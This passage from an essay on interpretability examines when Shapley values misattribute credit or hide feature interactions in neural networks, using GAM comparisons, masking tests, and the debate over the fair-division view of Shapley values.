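When the features have a correlation of 0.5 and both equal 1, the Shapley values are 0.75 for $X_1$ and 0.25 for $X_2$. $X_2$ gets a quarter of the output even though the network ignores it and the GAM passes the test. The matched fill-in has mixed the data's correlations into the explanation, as with the aircraft and the runway.

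The paper's own theorems predict this. Its third theorem is that the functions without interactions are only some of the functions a GAM can represent, and that the GAM class is strictly larger as soon as features are correlated. In this example, hardly any functions without interactions remain. For an output of $\alpha X_1 + \beta X_2$, the interaction is

$$-\rho\,(\beta x_1 + \alpha x_2),$$

which is zero for all inputs only if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both zero. With any correlation at all, the guarantee for Shapley values covers only constant functions, while a GAM can represent every choice of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. A matching GAM is therefore not enough to satisfy the condition of the theorem.

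If we fill in content from other inputs instead, $X_2$ gets a Shapley value of 0, as it should. However, the network then runs on combinations that may not occur in the data, which the comparison with the GAM does not cover. In the coastal pictures example, a GAM that adds 3 for each half showing sea matches the network on every available photograph, although the network's logit rises only when both halves show sea. If half the photographs show sea, each half of a sea picture has a Shapley value of 1.5 in both models. This value is entirely a main effect in the GAM, but in the network the main effects are zero and the value is half of an interaction of 3. The GAM therefore passes the test and has the same Shapley values as the network, but it is wrong about what each half does alone.

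When a GAM with main effects only cannot match the network, Shapley values may hide interactions between features. This happened on the bike data, where a single Shapley value for the hour hides its interaction with working days. A poor fit is a less useful warning for photographs than for tables, because a GAM needs one formula for all the photographs.

We can test this more directly by fitting an additive model to the network's outputs on masked versions of the input we want to explain, with the same fill-in as for the Shapley values. If R-squared is 1 on all the masks, the Shapley values equal the fitted effects and predict the network's output on every mask exactly. The function $2ab$ fails this test.

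### A fair division of the output

Defenders of Shapley values can reply that dividing credit has a different purpose from predicting. Suppose that two people earn 2 by working together and nothing separately. Paying each of them 1 is fair, but it doesn't imply that either could earn 1 alone. Similarly, the credit for an interaction must be assigned to its features if the total is to be right, and an equal split favours none of them. On this view, the Shapley values of $2ab$ are correct, and R-squared measures how well they predict, which they were never supposed to do.

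Enouen and Liu similarly defend Shapley values against tests based on derivatives. A Shapley value describes the height of a feature's curve at one point, not its slope. If the output is $x^2$ and averages 1 over the data, then at $x = -2$ the Shapley value is 4 − 1 = 3, but a small increase in $x$ lowers the output. These facts are consistent, and computing the Shapley values at neighbouring points would show the slope. Bordt and von Luxburg also stress that, unlike methods such as LIME, Shapley values do not approximate the function around an input.

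The comparison with people sharing a reward has limits. Shapley originally assumed that joining forces never makes a group worse off, but adding a region to a picture can lower the logit. For this kind of reason, Enouen and Liu write in their survey that it is "a stretch" to describe explanations of networks as game-theoretic. Fairness also matters to workers but not to image regions, so the equal split needs another justification, such as its simplicity. Faith-Shap does not fit this defence well either, because Tsai and colleagues justify Faith-Shap by how closely its values approximate the network's output on all the masks.

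Whether the defence succeeds depends on how the reader uses the Shapley values. In the example of the two tumour spots, each spot has a value of 0.5, which is a reasonable way to divide the credit for the diagnosis. But a doctor who expects covering one spot to lower the logit by 0.5 will be wrong. Covering one spot leaves the logit unchanged, and covering both lowers it by 1.
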